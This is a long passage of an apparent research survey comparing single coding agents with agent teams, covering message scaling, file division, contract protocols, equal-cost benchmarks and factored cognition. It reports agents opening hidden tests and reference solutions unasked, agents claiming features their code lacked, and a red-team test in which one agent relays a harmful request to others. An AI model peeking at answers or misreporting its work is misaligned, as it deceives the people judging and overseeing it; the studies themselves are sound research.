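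Sharing the requirements was also only one of several changes in the ParallACT condition. The agents received instructions to solve the problem together, with a warning that their changes would be merged and that both requirements had to hold afterwards. They could also wait up to 90 seconds for a message. Any of these changes might have helped, particularly the waiting, because late reading was so common. ParallACT doesn't include a condition with both requirements and no messages, which would be the closest equivalent of Chacón Sartori's experiment. The two studies are therefore compatible if parallel agents need to settle shared decisions before they write, and a common specification helps them do so but isn't enough.

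### How messages grow with the team

ParallACT has only two agents, so it can't show whether communication becomes unaffordable in larger teams. Destefanis and Aste measured this with teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents. On the task where each agent held part of one specification, teams of two, four and eight sent an average of 6.1, 28.5 and 71.3 messages. On the four-step processing chain, the number of messages was roughly proportional to

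n^1.92

for *n* agents, so doubling the team multiplied the messages by about 3.8. The number of channels in Brooks's formula grows at nearly the same rate in large teams.

They nevertheless call the quadratic cost "real but shallow", because most of the growth came from the early round of introductions. In teams of two, each agent sent the other about three messages, while in teams of eight, each agent sent each teammate an average of 1.27. The timing of the introductions varied. In one set of runs on the shared specification, 90% of the pairs that ever talked had first done so within the first fifth of the messaging period. In another set with identical instructions, teams of eight didn't reach 90% until about three-fifths of the way through.

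On a sixteen-step chain, the total number of messages stopped growing after teams reached eight agents. Teams of four sent 21.4 messages per run, teams of eight sent 47.0 and teams of sixteen sent 46.8. From eight to sixteen agents, messages to one named agent fell from 34.6 to 12.2, while broadcasts to the whole team rose from 12.3 to 34.0.

But a broadcast counts as one message when an agent sends it and may have fifteen readers. If every agent read every broadcast, the number of messages read would be

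8 agents: 34.6 + 12.3 × 7 ≈ 121

16 agents: 12.2 + 34.0 × 15 ≈ 522

Doubling the team would therefore more than quadruple the reading, even though the number of messages sent stayed the same. Reading a message takes less compute than writing one, but each message also lengthens the recipient's trace.

### Putting shared information in files

An agent can also reach many readers by writing a file. To tell seven other agents that a valid order must have a positive quantity, it can write one file instead of seven messages. Destefanis and Aste tested this by requiring some teams to pass all shared information through files. On the shared-specification task, this reduced the tokens that the models wrote by about 25% with four agents and 42% with eight, compared with teams that could choose how to share information. At list prices, the cost of output with eight agents fell from about $4.30 to $2.50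 per run. The text that agents reread at each step also fell, from about 10.5 million tokens to 6.6 million.

The same rule increased output on the processing chain by about 17% with four agents and 10% with eight, because the agents on that task already passed their work along in files. With sixteen agents on the longer chain, it raised the tokens per run from 333,000 to 578,000, and every run succeeded with or without it. Requiring files therefore helps when agents would otherwise repeat themselves in messages, but it wastes tokens when they already communicate through their work.

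Naming one agent as coordinator had less effect. It didn't reliably improve success, and the other agents didn't send the coordinator noticeably more of their messages. The only difference was a line in the coordinator's own instructions, so this is weak evidence about orchestrators that assign the work.

Repeating the runs sometimes gave surprisingly different results. On the processing chain, the growth exponent barely changed, from 1.92 in one set of runs to 1.93 in another. On the shared specification, it was 1.76 in one set and 2.44 in the other, so doubling the team multiplied messages by 3.4 in the first case and 5.4 in the second. One configuration averaged 31.4 messages per run the first time and 2.0 the second, with the same model and instructions. The 42% saving also varied, from 36% to 49%. A single run is therefore very weak evidence of how an agent team usually communicates,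 especially when the task leaves the agents free to organise themselves.

The success rates are also less reliable because agents opened the hidden tests in 234 runs and the reference solution in 77, although nobody had told them to look. Destefanis and Aste then ran 244 more teams with decoys in place of those files, and agents opened the decoy test file in 80% of runs. In these runs, requiring files again cut the number of messages sharply, and naming a coordinator again made no difference to success.

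### Dividing code along its dependencies

The invoice calculation results suggest that better task division can help where discussion fails. Every team of eight failed the calculation despite a lot of discussion, but nine out of ten runs with two or four agents succeeded. In the smaller teams, the same agent wrote both the tax step and the formatting step, so it could reconcile their rounding rules without talking to anyone.

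Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Parallelism Pays Off*, built a system called Co-Coder that tries to find such divisions automatically. A good division, by their definition, has a low value of

T = W + α × C

Here W is the time taken by the longest chain of work that must happen in order, including files that one agent must write in turn. C is the total strength of the dependencies between files assigned to different agents, and α sets how heavily communication about those dependencies counts relative to work. Giving every file to one agent makes C zero and W as large as possible, while giving each file its own agent shortens W but requires agents to communicate about every dependency.

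Before coding starts, a language model turns the project's requirements into a list of planned files, with the functions each will define and the other files it will use. Co-Coder estimates the work in each file from the length of its entry in this list. It rates a dependency between two files as stronger when one uses more of the names that the other defines.

Co-Coder then divides the files in three steps. First, it sets aside the hubs, giving each file that many others use its own agent and assigning the files that use many others to one agent together. Next, a program called Infomap groups the remaining files. It models a random walk along the dependencies, following strong ones more often, and looks for groups in which the walk tends to stay. Finally, Co-Coder splits off files that depend on the same file in their group but not on each other, so that agents can write them in parallel.

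In an invented example, an online shop has six files. `money` takes 2 minutes to write, `tax` and `stock` take 4 each, `invoice` and `shipping` take 6 each, and `app` takes 3. `invoice` depends on `tax`, and `shipping` depends on `stock`, each with a strength of 5. Those four files each use `money`, and `app` uses all four, with a strength of 1 for each link. If α is 1, the possible divisions compare as follows.

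| Division | W | C | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent writes everything | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| One agent per file | 15 | 18 | 33 |
| `money` / `tax` + `shipping` / `stock` + `invoice` / `app` | 15 | 18 | 33 |
| `money` / `tax` + `invoice` / `stock` + `shipping` / `app` | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| `money` + `tax` + `invoice` + `app` / `stock` + `shipping` | 15 | 4 | 19 |

Co-Coder would choose the fourth division. It removes `money` and `app` as hubs, and the remaining files form two obvious groups. The third division uses the same number of agents and takes as long, but separates both closely related pairs and gets no benefit from its larger groups.

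The last division is better still, but Co-Coder wouldn't find it, because its three steps are rules of thumb that usually lower T and it doesn't compare T across divisions. Separating `money` does little harm in a large project, where the files that use it are spread across many groups anyway, but here it adds communication without saving time. Yang and colleagues say that when almost every file in a project depends on almost every other, the method produces a single group and the work becomes sequential.

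Agents start each file as soon as the files it depends on are finished, so they can read the real code instead of guessing what it will look like. A leader then runs the tests and sends each failure to the agent that owns the faulty file.

Yang and colleagues tested the system on 10 small projects from DevEval and 18 larger ones from CodeProjectEval, all with GPT-5 mini. The larger projects averaged about 12 files and 2,400 lines.

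| Arrangement | DevEval: tests passed, time, cost | CodeProjectEval: tests passed, time, cost |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 56.8%, 800 s, $0.25 | 20.1%, 2,756 s, $1.03 |
| One agent per file | 57.7%, 806 s, $0.36 | 23.3%, 1,771 s, $1.65 |
| Claude Code agent team | 54.1%, 536 s, $0.23 | 16.3%, 680 s, $0.38 |
| Co-Coder | 68.1%, 442 s, $0.18 | 34.1%, 1,315 s, $0.67 |

Co-Coder was better than the single agent on all three measures, which is rare for an agent team. The lower cost is plausible because dividing the work shortens the traces. Compared with using one agent per file, Co-Coder cost less than half as much on the larger projects and passed more tests, even though both systems ran in parallel from the same plan. Some of that advantage may come from Co-Coder's scheduling and repairs, which the table doesn't separate from how it divides the work.

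GPT-5 mini is a small model, though, and even Co-Coder passed only about a third of the tests on the larger projects. Kim and colleagues found that an orchestrator could help a weak model and hurt a strong one on the same tasks, so a more capable single agent might have closed the gap. The Claude Code team is a poor comparison because it ran on GPT-5 mini instead of the Claude models it was designed for. On one project it spent an average of two cents and passed no tests, so it probably stopped before doing much work.

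### Agreements that software can check

Careful division still leaves some dependencies between agents. In *AECP*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) proposed that agents exchange only structured records, which the harness then acts on. They first examined teams that used ordinary messages, and estimated that these teams used 26.8% of their tokens exploring code that another agent had already explored and 22.2% on rework after incompatible decisions. A language model classified the token use, so the exact shares are uncertain, but they suggest that better coordination might have prevented the problems that took up nearly half of the tokens.

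Their system, the Artifact-Exclusive Communication Protocol (AECP), has two kinds of record. One contains a finding and the part of the code it applies to, such as that the function `getUserProfile` returns nothing when the user doesn't exist. When another agent opens that function, the harness adds the finding to the text it returns. The other agent doesn't have to check for messages or remember one from an hour ago, which was a major weakness of the ParallACT agents. A finding can also come with a short test, and the harness stops distributing the finding if the test fails.

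The other kind of record is a contract, which gives a function's name, inputs and output. The harness turns the contract into a placeholder that other agents can use before the real function exists. When the author submits the finished code, the harness compares it with the contract and rejects the code if it can prove a mismatch. If the author changes the contract, every agent that has registered a dependency on it must read the new version before finishing.

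These rules address CooperBench's broken promises fairly directly. If a setting is in the contract, an agent can no longer report that it has added the setting when the code doesn't contain it. But the harness checks the code without running it, so it can miss disagreements about behaviour. For example, a function that returns a price in pence satisfies a contract that asks for a whole number, even if every other agent expects pounds.

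Xue and colleagues tested AECP with five models on three benchmarks that require building a whole Python project. Each team had three workers, and the plan and division of files were the same however the workers communicated. On average, single agents passed 47.1% of the hidden tests and AECP teams passed 52.1%. AECP teams scored 28.2% higher in relative terms than teams using free messages, which puts the free-message teams at about 41%, below the single agents. AECP teams also took 16.5% less time than free-message teams. Since the two kinds of team differed only in how they communicated, this is strong evidence that the method of communication matters even after the work is divided.

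AECP's advantage over a strong single agent was small. With Opus 4.8, AECP scored 70% on one benchmark, compared with 71% for the single agent, and 68% on another, compared with 65%. In a single set of runs with Opus 4.6, the single agent did best on easy projects and slightly better than AECP on medium ones, while AECP did best on hard ones. When the leader could choose the number of workers, it assigned one worker to 39 of 104 projects. Those projects scored the same as with three workers and took an average of 403 seconds instead of 749.

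The records also saved tokens compared with a team in which workers couldn't see each other's unfinished code and a manager merged it. With Opus 4.6 on one benchmark, that team used 12.3 million tokens per project. Letting the workers share files and findings reduced this to 9.2 million, and adding contracts reduced it to 8.0 million. The single agent used 6.4 million.

Removing messages also had a security benefit. Xue and colleagues instructed one agent in a team to pass a harmful request to the others. When agents could message each other freely, the request reached another agent in 19 of 20 cases, and another agent carried it out in 8. With AECP, it reached no other agent, because the instructed agent had no way to send a message. The test didn't cover harmful text in a finding or in the shared code, which the other agents would still read.

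Across all the tests, AECP used 46% more tokens than a single agent. Xue and colleagues argue that a larger budget wouldn't have helped the single agent, because it stopped on its own in 97% of runs. That is a good argument against just raising its step limit, but the extra tokens could have gone toward a review in a fresh context or, in many cases, part of a second attempt.

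## Late 2026: one agent and a team compared at equal cost

AECP's teams passed more tests than single agents but also used more tokens, and most of the other favourable results for teams have the same problem. Suppose one agent writes a correct program half the time, at $5 per attempt, and a test can recognise a correct program. Four separate attempts cost $20, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

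1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.94

An equal-cost comparison measures one agent against a team after both have spent the same amount. Without it, a team that succeeds 80% of the time for $20 looks much better than one agent that succeeds 50% of the time for $5, even though four attempts by the single agent would cost the same as the team and achieve more.

### What a message can carry

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to win such comparisons. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the messages that a team's agents write from that same material. The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, then gives

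I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a shop's prices are equally likely to be in pounds or pence, and the context shows which. The context carries one bit about the right unit. A summary that omits the unit carries none, and an agent that reads only the summary will guess wrong half the time.

The proof is that an agent that has C can write M for itself and then answer in the same way as an agent that reads only M. Its lowest achievable error rate therefore can't be higher than that of an agent that reads only M.

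However, this inequality compares the best possible reader of C with the best possible reader of M, and a real model may use a long context badly. Tran and Kiela represent this by replacing C with a degraded version, C̃. The inequality doesn't imply that I(Y; C̃) is at least as large as I(Y; M), so a team with good messages can outperform a single agent that uses its context poorly.

The argument also depends on the team learning nothing from outside C. A subagent that runs a program and reports the output adds a fact that the main agent didn't have. *PACE* lists parallel tools and separate execution environments among the ways a team can get around the bound. A single agent could run the same program, but the output would then take up space in its context. For coding, much of the question therefore has to be settled by experiment rather than by the theorem.

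### Questions with a fixed thinking budget

Tran and Kiela tested the prediction on questions that require linking several facts, using two question sets and four models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families. They limited the total number of thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. The single agent could use the whole budget in one call, while the teams had to split it. The table shows average accuracy for the single agent and two of the five kinds of team.

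| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Team working in sequence | Debating team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The teams won only when the budget was 100 thinking tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. The text of their messages may have helped them there, since it didn't count toward the budget.

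The budget was a ceiling, and the single agent often stayed well below it. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 1,000 tokens, it averaged 217 to 286 thinking tokens, depending on which systems answered correctly, while the sequential team averaged 483 to 565. The single agent was still more accurate on those questions. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, the debating team beat the ordinary single agent on the harder question set by three to five points at every budget from 500 tokens up. Much of that lead disappeared when Tran and Kiela told the single agent to list ambiguities and compare interpretations before answering.

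They also deliberately damaged the text to see when a team would catch up. The sequential team overtook the single agent when they masked 70% of the tokens or replaced them with random ones. Adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics, which is much closer to what happens in a long coding trace, narrowed the single agent's lead but didn't reverse it. The experiment used short questions without tools, so it is weak evidence about an agent that has worked on a program for ten hours.

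### Codex with and without subagents

In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) ran the most thorough equal-cost comparison on software. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which can start subagents when the user permits it. They gave the main agent permission in one sentence and let it decide how many subagents to start and what to ask them to do.

The tasks came from two benchmarks that require building a whole program. NL2Repo gives the agent a written specification of a Python library. ProgramBench gives it a program's documentation and a working copy that it can run but whose source code it can't read, and the agent must write a replacement that behaves the same way. The agent can check its replacement against this working copy, the reference program, on any input. Both benchmarks score the result with hidden tests.

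Lyu and colleagues drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and let each run continue until the agent reported that it was finished or four hours had passed. The table gives the average share of hidden tests passed and the average cost per run. They priced all three models at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates.

| Benchmark and model | Single agent | With subagents | Cost, single | Cost, with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
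| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | $3.02 | $11.56 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | $5.69 | $18.32 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | $1.77 | $5.52 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | $5.50 | $14.30 |

Subagents added between 1.2 and 4.7 points at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. For the model with the largest gain, more than half of that gain came from one program, hush, on which the single agent scored 13.0% and the team 87.7%. That model's median gain was 1.5 points. Two runs of the same arrangement on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average, so a result on any one program is very weak evidence.

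The team had no lead at equal cost. After $3 of spending on ProgramBench, the single GPT-5.6 Sol agent averaged 67.6%, while the team had not yet produced a program that passed any tests. The single agent stayed ahead at every budget up to about $23. Teams that used the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna for subagents finished about two points below the single agent on both benchmarks and still cost more.

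This comparison is slightly unfair to both sides. A team needs to spend money on exploration before it produces results. The single agent had usually declared itself finished after about $6, and nobody had yet asked it to use the other $12, so its score at $18 is its score at $6 carried forward.

The team was faster in one case, NL2Repo, where it had passed 47.2% of the tests after five minutes, compared with 16.9% for the single agent. NL2Repo tests each module separately, so modules that subagents write in parallel start passing tests immediately. ProgramBench tests the complete program, which can't run until an agent writes the file that connects the parts, and the team wrote that file later than the single agent did.

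### One sentence in place of a team

Subagents helped more with hard programs on ProgramBench, so Lyu and colleagues looked at 16 of the benchmark's 18 hard tasks. They first read 17 runs in which a GPT-5.6 Sol agent worked alone. In every run, the agent stopped right after one of its own checks passed. Some of those checks were poor. On skeema, a database tool, for example, the agent never connected to a working database.

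They then added a short instruction for the single agent to try out the reference program's whole interface before coding, record the results and check each one before finishing. The next table compares the effect of this instruction with that of subagents. Gains are averages in percentage points, with medians in brackets.

| Model | Single agent | Gain from subagents | Added cost | Gain from the instruction | Added cost |
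|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | 8.8 (4.9) | 275% | 6.7 (1.3) | 50% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | 6.0 (6.7) | 291% | 0.8 (2.5) | 5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | 2.8 (3.1) | 176% | −1.5 (−0.8) | −9% |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction recovered 6.7 of the 8.8 points at a fraction of the cost. Most of the recovery came from four programs (atlas, broot, gittype and skeema), where the instruction raised the single agent's score by an average of 21 points, as much as subagents did. On the other programs it added just over 1 point, while subagents added about 4.

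The similarity on those four programs is less surprising because GPT-5.6 Sol's main agent wrote the code itself and sent its subagents to try out the reference program. In ten runs covering these four programs and a fifth, it started 151 subagents, and none of them contributed a line to the final product. They mainly did the checking that the single agent had skipped.

The later models responded much less to the instruction. GPT-6.1 Sol already worked for 67 minutes on average before stopping, up from 32 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored 88% on atlas without help. Lyu and colleagues suggest that it had less checking left to do, and conclude that the benefit of subagents shrinks as models improve.

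The evidence that newer models need subagents less is only partly convincing, because it comes mainly from four programs where the older model had stopped far too early. On those four, the average gain from subagents fell from 21 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3 with GPT-6.1 Sol. On the other twelve it fell from 4.7 to 2.8, but only because of one result, on a networking library called quinn. There, a GPT-6.1 Sol subagent added a module that made every client call wait 30 seconds, and the team finished 28 points behind the single agent. Without quinn, the average gain on the remaining eleven programs rose from 3.4 points to 5.6, though quinn was a real team failure and should not be ignored.

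The instruction also doesn't always help. It didn't help GPT-5.6 Sol on the same four programs in a different harness. NL2Repo has no reference program, so Lyu and colleagues told the agent to check every example in the specification instead, and its scores fell on all four tasks they tried. The agent needs something reliable to check its work against. When they gave agents 93 of the 461 tests for sqlparse, a Python library in NL2Repo, the single agent scored 86.7% on the remaining tests and two teams scored 86.1% and 87.0%. Without those tests, the single agent scored 71.5% and a team scored 82.0%.

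### Runs in which nobody may stop early

To see what a single agent would do with more money, Lyu and colleagues did not let it stop when it chose. Whenever an agent declared itself finished, it received a message with the time remaining and a request to keep comparing its program with the reference. The single agent could work for up to 20 hours and the team usually for up to four, because the team spent money several times faster. The researchers also told the team to use up to 20 subagents aggressively and to give each its own module.

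The comparison used three hard programs: delta, which displays differences between files; lightningcss, which compresses style sheets; and solar, a compiler for the Solidity language. The table shows the team's lead over the single agent, in percentage points, after both had spent the same amount.

| Program | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| delta | +8.7 | +10.3 |
| lightningcss | +1.9 | +1.4 |
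| solar | −10.7 | −6.7 |

On delta, the single GPT-5.6 Sol agent was slightly ahead until both had spent about $100. The team then overtook it and led 84.0% to 75.2% at $260. The single agent had gained only half a point in its last eight hours, so a larger budget probably wouldn't have closed the gap. The team later reached 91.5%, at a total cost of $1,201.

This is the best evidence so far that a team can do better coding work for the same money. But it comes from one run on each side of a single program, which Lyu and colleagues chose partly because subagents had helped most there in the earlier runs. The leads on lightningcss are too small to distinguish from chance. On solar, the GPT-5.6 Sol team's main agent stopped working after 2.3 hours, but two further runs also finished below the single agent.

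The team's special instructions might explain part of the lead, since they told agents to divide the program into modules and test each one. On delta, after four hours, an ordinary single agent scored 54.1%, a single agent with the team's instructions but no subagents scored 57.6%, and the team scored 67.9%. The instructions therefore account for at most about a quarter of the lead.

### Starting again with an empty conversation

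Lyu and colleagues tested whether the team's advantage came only from the fresh context that each subagent starts with. They took the single agent's code after 8 to 12 hours, when progress had slowed, and continued it in two ways. One agent resumed the old conversation, with the usual compaction. The other started with an empty conversation and cleared it again every three hours.

The fresh agent led over the first hour on all three programs with both models, though its lead with GPT-5.6 Sol was under a point. The difference mattered most on delta with GPT-6.1 Sol. The resumed agent spent its first hour checking syntax highlighting, the one open item in its notes, and six hours later it passed exactly the same tests as before. The fresh agents read the notes and the manual, tried a wide range of options and quickly found other faults. At a total cost of $153, two series of fresh sessions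 had reached 91.7% and 89.3%. A team that had built the program from scratch had reached 90.1%, and an agent that kept its old conversation had reached 82.5%.

In that case, restarting one agent worked as well as using a team. Anthropic recommended fresh sessions as a way to keep working past the limit of the context window, but here they also helped when the agent was stuck. The notes seem to have caused some of the trouble, because the resumed agent treated the open items listed in them as the only problems.

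But with GPT-5.6 Sol on delta, the single agents, whether fresh or resumed, all still scored 5.5 to 8.7 points below the team at equal cost, so context rot can't explain the gap.

### Where modular code helped and where it broke

Lyu and colleagues' other explanation is modularity, meaning how finely the code is divided into files and functions. On delta, the single GPT-5.6 Sol agent put all 7,728 lines in one file. The team wrote 22 files, the largest of which held 12% of the lines. Dividing work among agents forces them to divide the code as well, and smaller pieces are usually easier to understand and change.

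The evidence for this is thin because nobody has tested a single agent in a long run where the only change was an instruction to write modules. On lightningcss, the single GPT-5.6 Sol agent also wrote one large file and did about as well as the team. Newer single agents also split their code into more files without being asked. In the long runs, the median number of files rose from 1 with GPT-5.6 Sol to 21 with GPT-6.1 Sol.

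Dividing the work into modules also left gaps between agents' assignments, as with the invoice teams' rounding rule. On an extra program, an interpreter for the Lua language, the main agent wrote the core and gave each of nine standard libraries to a different subagent. Two of those libraries need access to the interpreter's call stack, the record of which functions are currently running, but no agent provided it. This omission accounted for 69 of the 76 tests that only the single agent passed. The team scored 90.1% and the single agent 94.5%.

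But the main agent caused most of the damage. On solar, it added a check that rejected any string followed by a line break. Every line that imports another file contains such a string, so valid programs stopped compiling. The main agent then ran 27 tests, all on one-line programs, and all of them passed. When Lyu and colleagues gave the broken code to four new sessions, each wrote its own multi-line programs and found the fault within 4 to 38 minutes. This supports Cognition's experience that a reviewer does better without the programmer's context.

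Single agents made mistakes of this kind too, but teams made them more often and lost more tests. Among the long runs, 2 of 30 by teams ended with a program that didn't build, compared with none of 38 by single agents.

### The same comparison with Claude

A smaller set of runs in Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 gave broadly similar results. On ten ProgramBench tasks, subagents raised the average score from 90.7% to 95.5% at 3.1 times the cost, and almost all of the gain came from hard programs. On ten NL2Repo tasks, the average fell from 94.4% to 90.5% because of one library, whose hidden tests relied on helper functions that the team had left out.

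Opus 5.5 also stopped too early on atlas, at 81.7%. It reached 91.1% when told to continue for four hours and 91.5% when told to try out the reference program first.

Opus 5.5's subagents often wrote product code, unlike GPT-5.6 Sol's. In long runs, where the team had four hours and the single agent had eight, the Opus team beat the single agent on both delta and solar but cost about twice as much. In six shorter pairs of runs on the same two programs, where the team had two hours and the single agent had four, they did about equally well on average. Lyu and colleagues ran each main comparison only once, so the result on solar isn't strong evidence that Claude's teams avoid the problems OpenAI's teams had.

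### Subagents against the clock

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) made a related comparison in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, but matched time instead of cost. They ran 354 tasks with and without subagents in Codex, Claude Code and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code. In most cases, subagents raised token use substantially, up to 3.31 times.

The results varied widely between products. With subagents, the share of NL2Repo tasks fully solved rose from 34.6% to 57.7% for Codex but fell from 57.7% to 46.2% for Kimi Code. On the small repairs in SWE-bench Verified, subagents lowered Claude Code's success rate from 83% to 59% even though they doubled its token use. The benchmark has faulty tests, but a drop that large suggests that the subagents interfered with the work.

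Some failures came from bad planning. Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a tool for processing genetic sequences. After 17.5 minutes, its main agent assigned 22 seqtk commands to 20 subagents and waited for all of them, assuming they had two hours. Only two subagents had reported back when time ran out. The submitted program lacked some commands and passed 92 of 440 tests.

### What extra workers are best used for

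Cohere Labs, the research group of the AI company Cohere, asked a slightly different question. Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, took a single agent as the starting point and looked for the best way to spend additional money on a team. They measured

(team's score − single agent's score) / (team's cost − single agent's cost)

for different arrangements on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. A lead agent assigned the work, and its workers saw only their own assignments.

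Teams of only GPT-5.6 Sol agents scored higher than a single Sol agent but cost three to seven times as much. Workers were most useful for planning, which here meant trying out the reference program and gathering information before the lead wrote any code. A team that delegated only planning scored as well as one that also delegated coding and testing, and cost half as much.

The planners could be weaker models. A Sol lead with Luna planners achieved 47.5% of the gain of an all-Sol team for 13.9% of the additional cost. When Luna workers wrote code instead, the team did worse than a single Sol agent and cost more. Adding planners kept improving the score up to 16 planners, the largest number tested, while adding coders and testers stopped helping after four. The coders rarely wrote to the same file, but they split the program into more pieces for the lead to put together.

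These results fit Chase's advice to have several agents read but only one write. They may not apply where planning is easy. On a small benchmark that provides each library's layout in advance, delegating the coding helped most.

Samway and colleagues also let agents send messages while they worked. Messaging did not change the scores of the two stronger models, but it lowered those of teams of Luna agents by 4 to 7 points. Most messages were reports to the lead, which received each worker's results anyway.

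However, they did not give the single agent the team's budget, so their study doesn't establish that a team is the best use of the money. According to Lyu and colleagues, the Cohere experiments also show that a better prompt alone gives a single agent part of the team's gain.

Samway and colleagues found the largest gains on easy programs, while Lyu and colleagues found them on hard ones. One possible reason is that Samway and colleagues ran the models at medium reasoning effort, where a single agent made only 19 to 22 tool calls per task. The agent may have stopped too early even on easy programs, leaving much for a team to fix.

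### Equal-cost results that favour teams

Two other studies report that a team still outperformed a single agent at equal cost. *CodeTeam* (Wang et al., 2026) compared a team that plans, writes and checks whole projects with a single agent that used the same computing time. The team passed 48.25% of the tests and the single agent 45.80%. This lead of about two and a half points, across 520 records for each system, is modest, and extra computation had already narrowed it.

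*Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) reports a larger difference in speeding up existing software. At a cost of $300 each, a single Opus 5.5 agent made the program 1.65 times as fast on an AMD MI350X chip, and a team using the same model made it 2.13 times as fast. Speed is easy to measure and agents can try many separate improvements at once, so this work suits a team, as Carlini's compiler did while hundreds of tests were still failing.

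In a second comparison, a team and a single agent each had two identical Macs, 20 hours and a $1,000 budget to speed up a program that runs language models. When each had spent $200, their results were close, with the single agent ahead on the task it had been optimising and the team ahead on two others. The single agent took all 20 hours to spend that $200, while the team spent it in about eight hours and went on to spend $509 in total. The team's final version produced 30.3 tokens per second, compared with 28.2 for the single agent's and 26.7 at the start. Much of the team's advantage here came from using its budget faster, which helps someone with a deadline even if each dollar buys no more work than it would with one agent.

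## What the software results say about dividing reasoning among AI workers

Coding teams' performance suffered most when two agents made decisions that had to fit together without seeing each other's. Factored cognition, the idea of solving a hard problem by splitting it into small questions, would use many more workers and give each far less context. Alignment researchers debated whether it could work years before anyone ran these coding teams, relying mostly on evidence about people.

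### Fifteen minutes and a hundred assistants

In 2016 Paul Christiano defined HCH by imagining a person, Hugh, who can consult a machine while answering a question. The machine answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. In effect, Hugh consults copies of himself, who consult further copies, without end. Christiano offered this as a precise definition of a person's considered judgement. He didn't know whether practical versions would be as capable as the models inside them, and he expected that a more cautious Hugh would make the system safer but less capable.

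A finite version appears in Ought's *Factored Cognition*. Ought, a non-profit, set out to test how far people could divide thinking in this way. Suppose you have 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. They also get 15 minutes each, but they work so fast that you receive their answers at once. Now give each copy 100 assistants, and give those assistants 100 each. The tree then contains

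1 + 100 + 10,000 + 1,000,000 = 1,010,101

workers, who put in about 250,000 hours, or 126 years of full-time work. Yet no worker has read more than a person can read in a quarter of an hour.

In a talk, Ought (2018) described a system in which each worker sees one question and can reply, write notes or ask sub-questions, each of which goes to a different person. Workers share information only through questions and answers. A whole book won't fit in a question, so they can also pass pointers, or references to larger pieces of text or data. Each worker has a budget to divide among the sub-questions, and can use some of it to ask how to approach the problem before starting.

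Ought isolated the workers because developers can't easily tell what an AI system's reasoning is aimed at if they train it only on its results. It wanted to record people's small steps, train models to imitate them and then run larger trees of those models. Any bad outcome would have to come from a series of steps that people endorse, which Ought called far from a guarantee but a much better starting point. Ought also said that some problems might not divide this way, such as an exercise from halfway through a mathematics textbook. A reader who gets that far has built up concepts over weeks, and it isn't clear how a crowd of people with 15 minutes each could replace that reader.

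### Forty puzzles, ten minutes at a time

Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher who writes as bshlgrs (2017), proposed an early test of divided reasoning, a game in which a chain of people work on a programming puzzle for ten minutes each and email their notes to the next player. He expected the extra time needed to depend on the task. Building the visible part of an app is often a series of obvious small steps, so he thought the chain would take less than twice as long as he would alone, though longer if the previous programmer's style was very different from his. He doubted that any number of copies of him could translate a complicated English sentence into good French this way.

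In *Solving math problems by relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe the trials that followed between September and November 2018. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a collection of math problems that require a program to solve. One is to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and shared code. In all, 103 programmers started 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours on them and solved four.

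Players solved only four of the 40 puzzles, but many of the rest may have gone unsolved simply because people stopped working on them. The 48 hours of play averaged 72 minutes per puzzle, and Goldhaber and Evans estimate that one player alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Fifteen of the chains had five players or fewer, so they stopped within 50 minutes. The experiment also had no group of solo players for comparison. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relay is probably less efficient for inexperienced players, who might improve with practice.

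Individual chains are more informative than the total. The longest had 41 players, who worked for almost seven hours in all. It failed at least partly because no player found a mistake in one line of code during their ten-minute turn. One player recalled spending a whole turn reading a ten-page document that gave no clear next step. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, that didn't require understanding the whole puzzle.

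Such jobs resemble microtask programming. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming*, Aghayi and LaToza describe a system in which a developer might receive a short description of a function's purpose and some unfinished code, then add one behaviour to the code. The worker needs little context because someone else has already decided what the function is for.

Relay was much closer to a single coding agent that has to start a new session every ten minutes than to a tree of questions and sub-questions, so it wasn't really a test of HCH. According to Ought's *Progress update* (2018), the software didn't enforce a tree structure. Every player saw the whole puzzle, inherited all the notes and changed the same code, and only one person worked at a time. The failures therefore came from handing work over from one player to the next.

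### Wentworth's objection and the replies

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth thought the relay trials confirmed that people can't divide hard thinking well. A participant had told him that the notes were mostly useless, that players kept repeating work, and that eventually one person would ignore the document and solve the puzzle in a single turn. Goldhaber and Evans give a more mixed account, in which players on at least one puzzle quickly built on each other's work and got the right answer.

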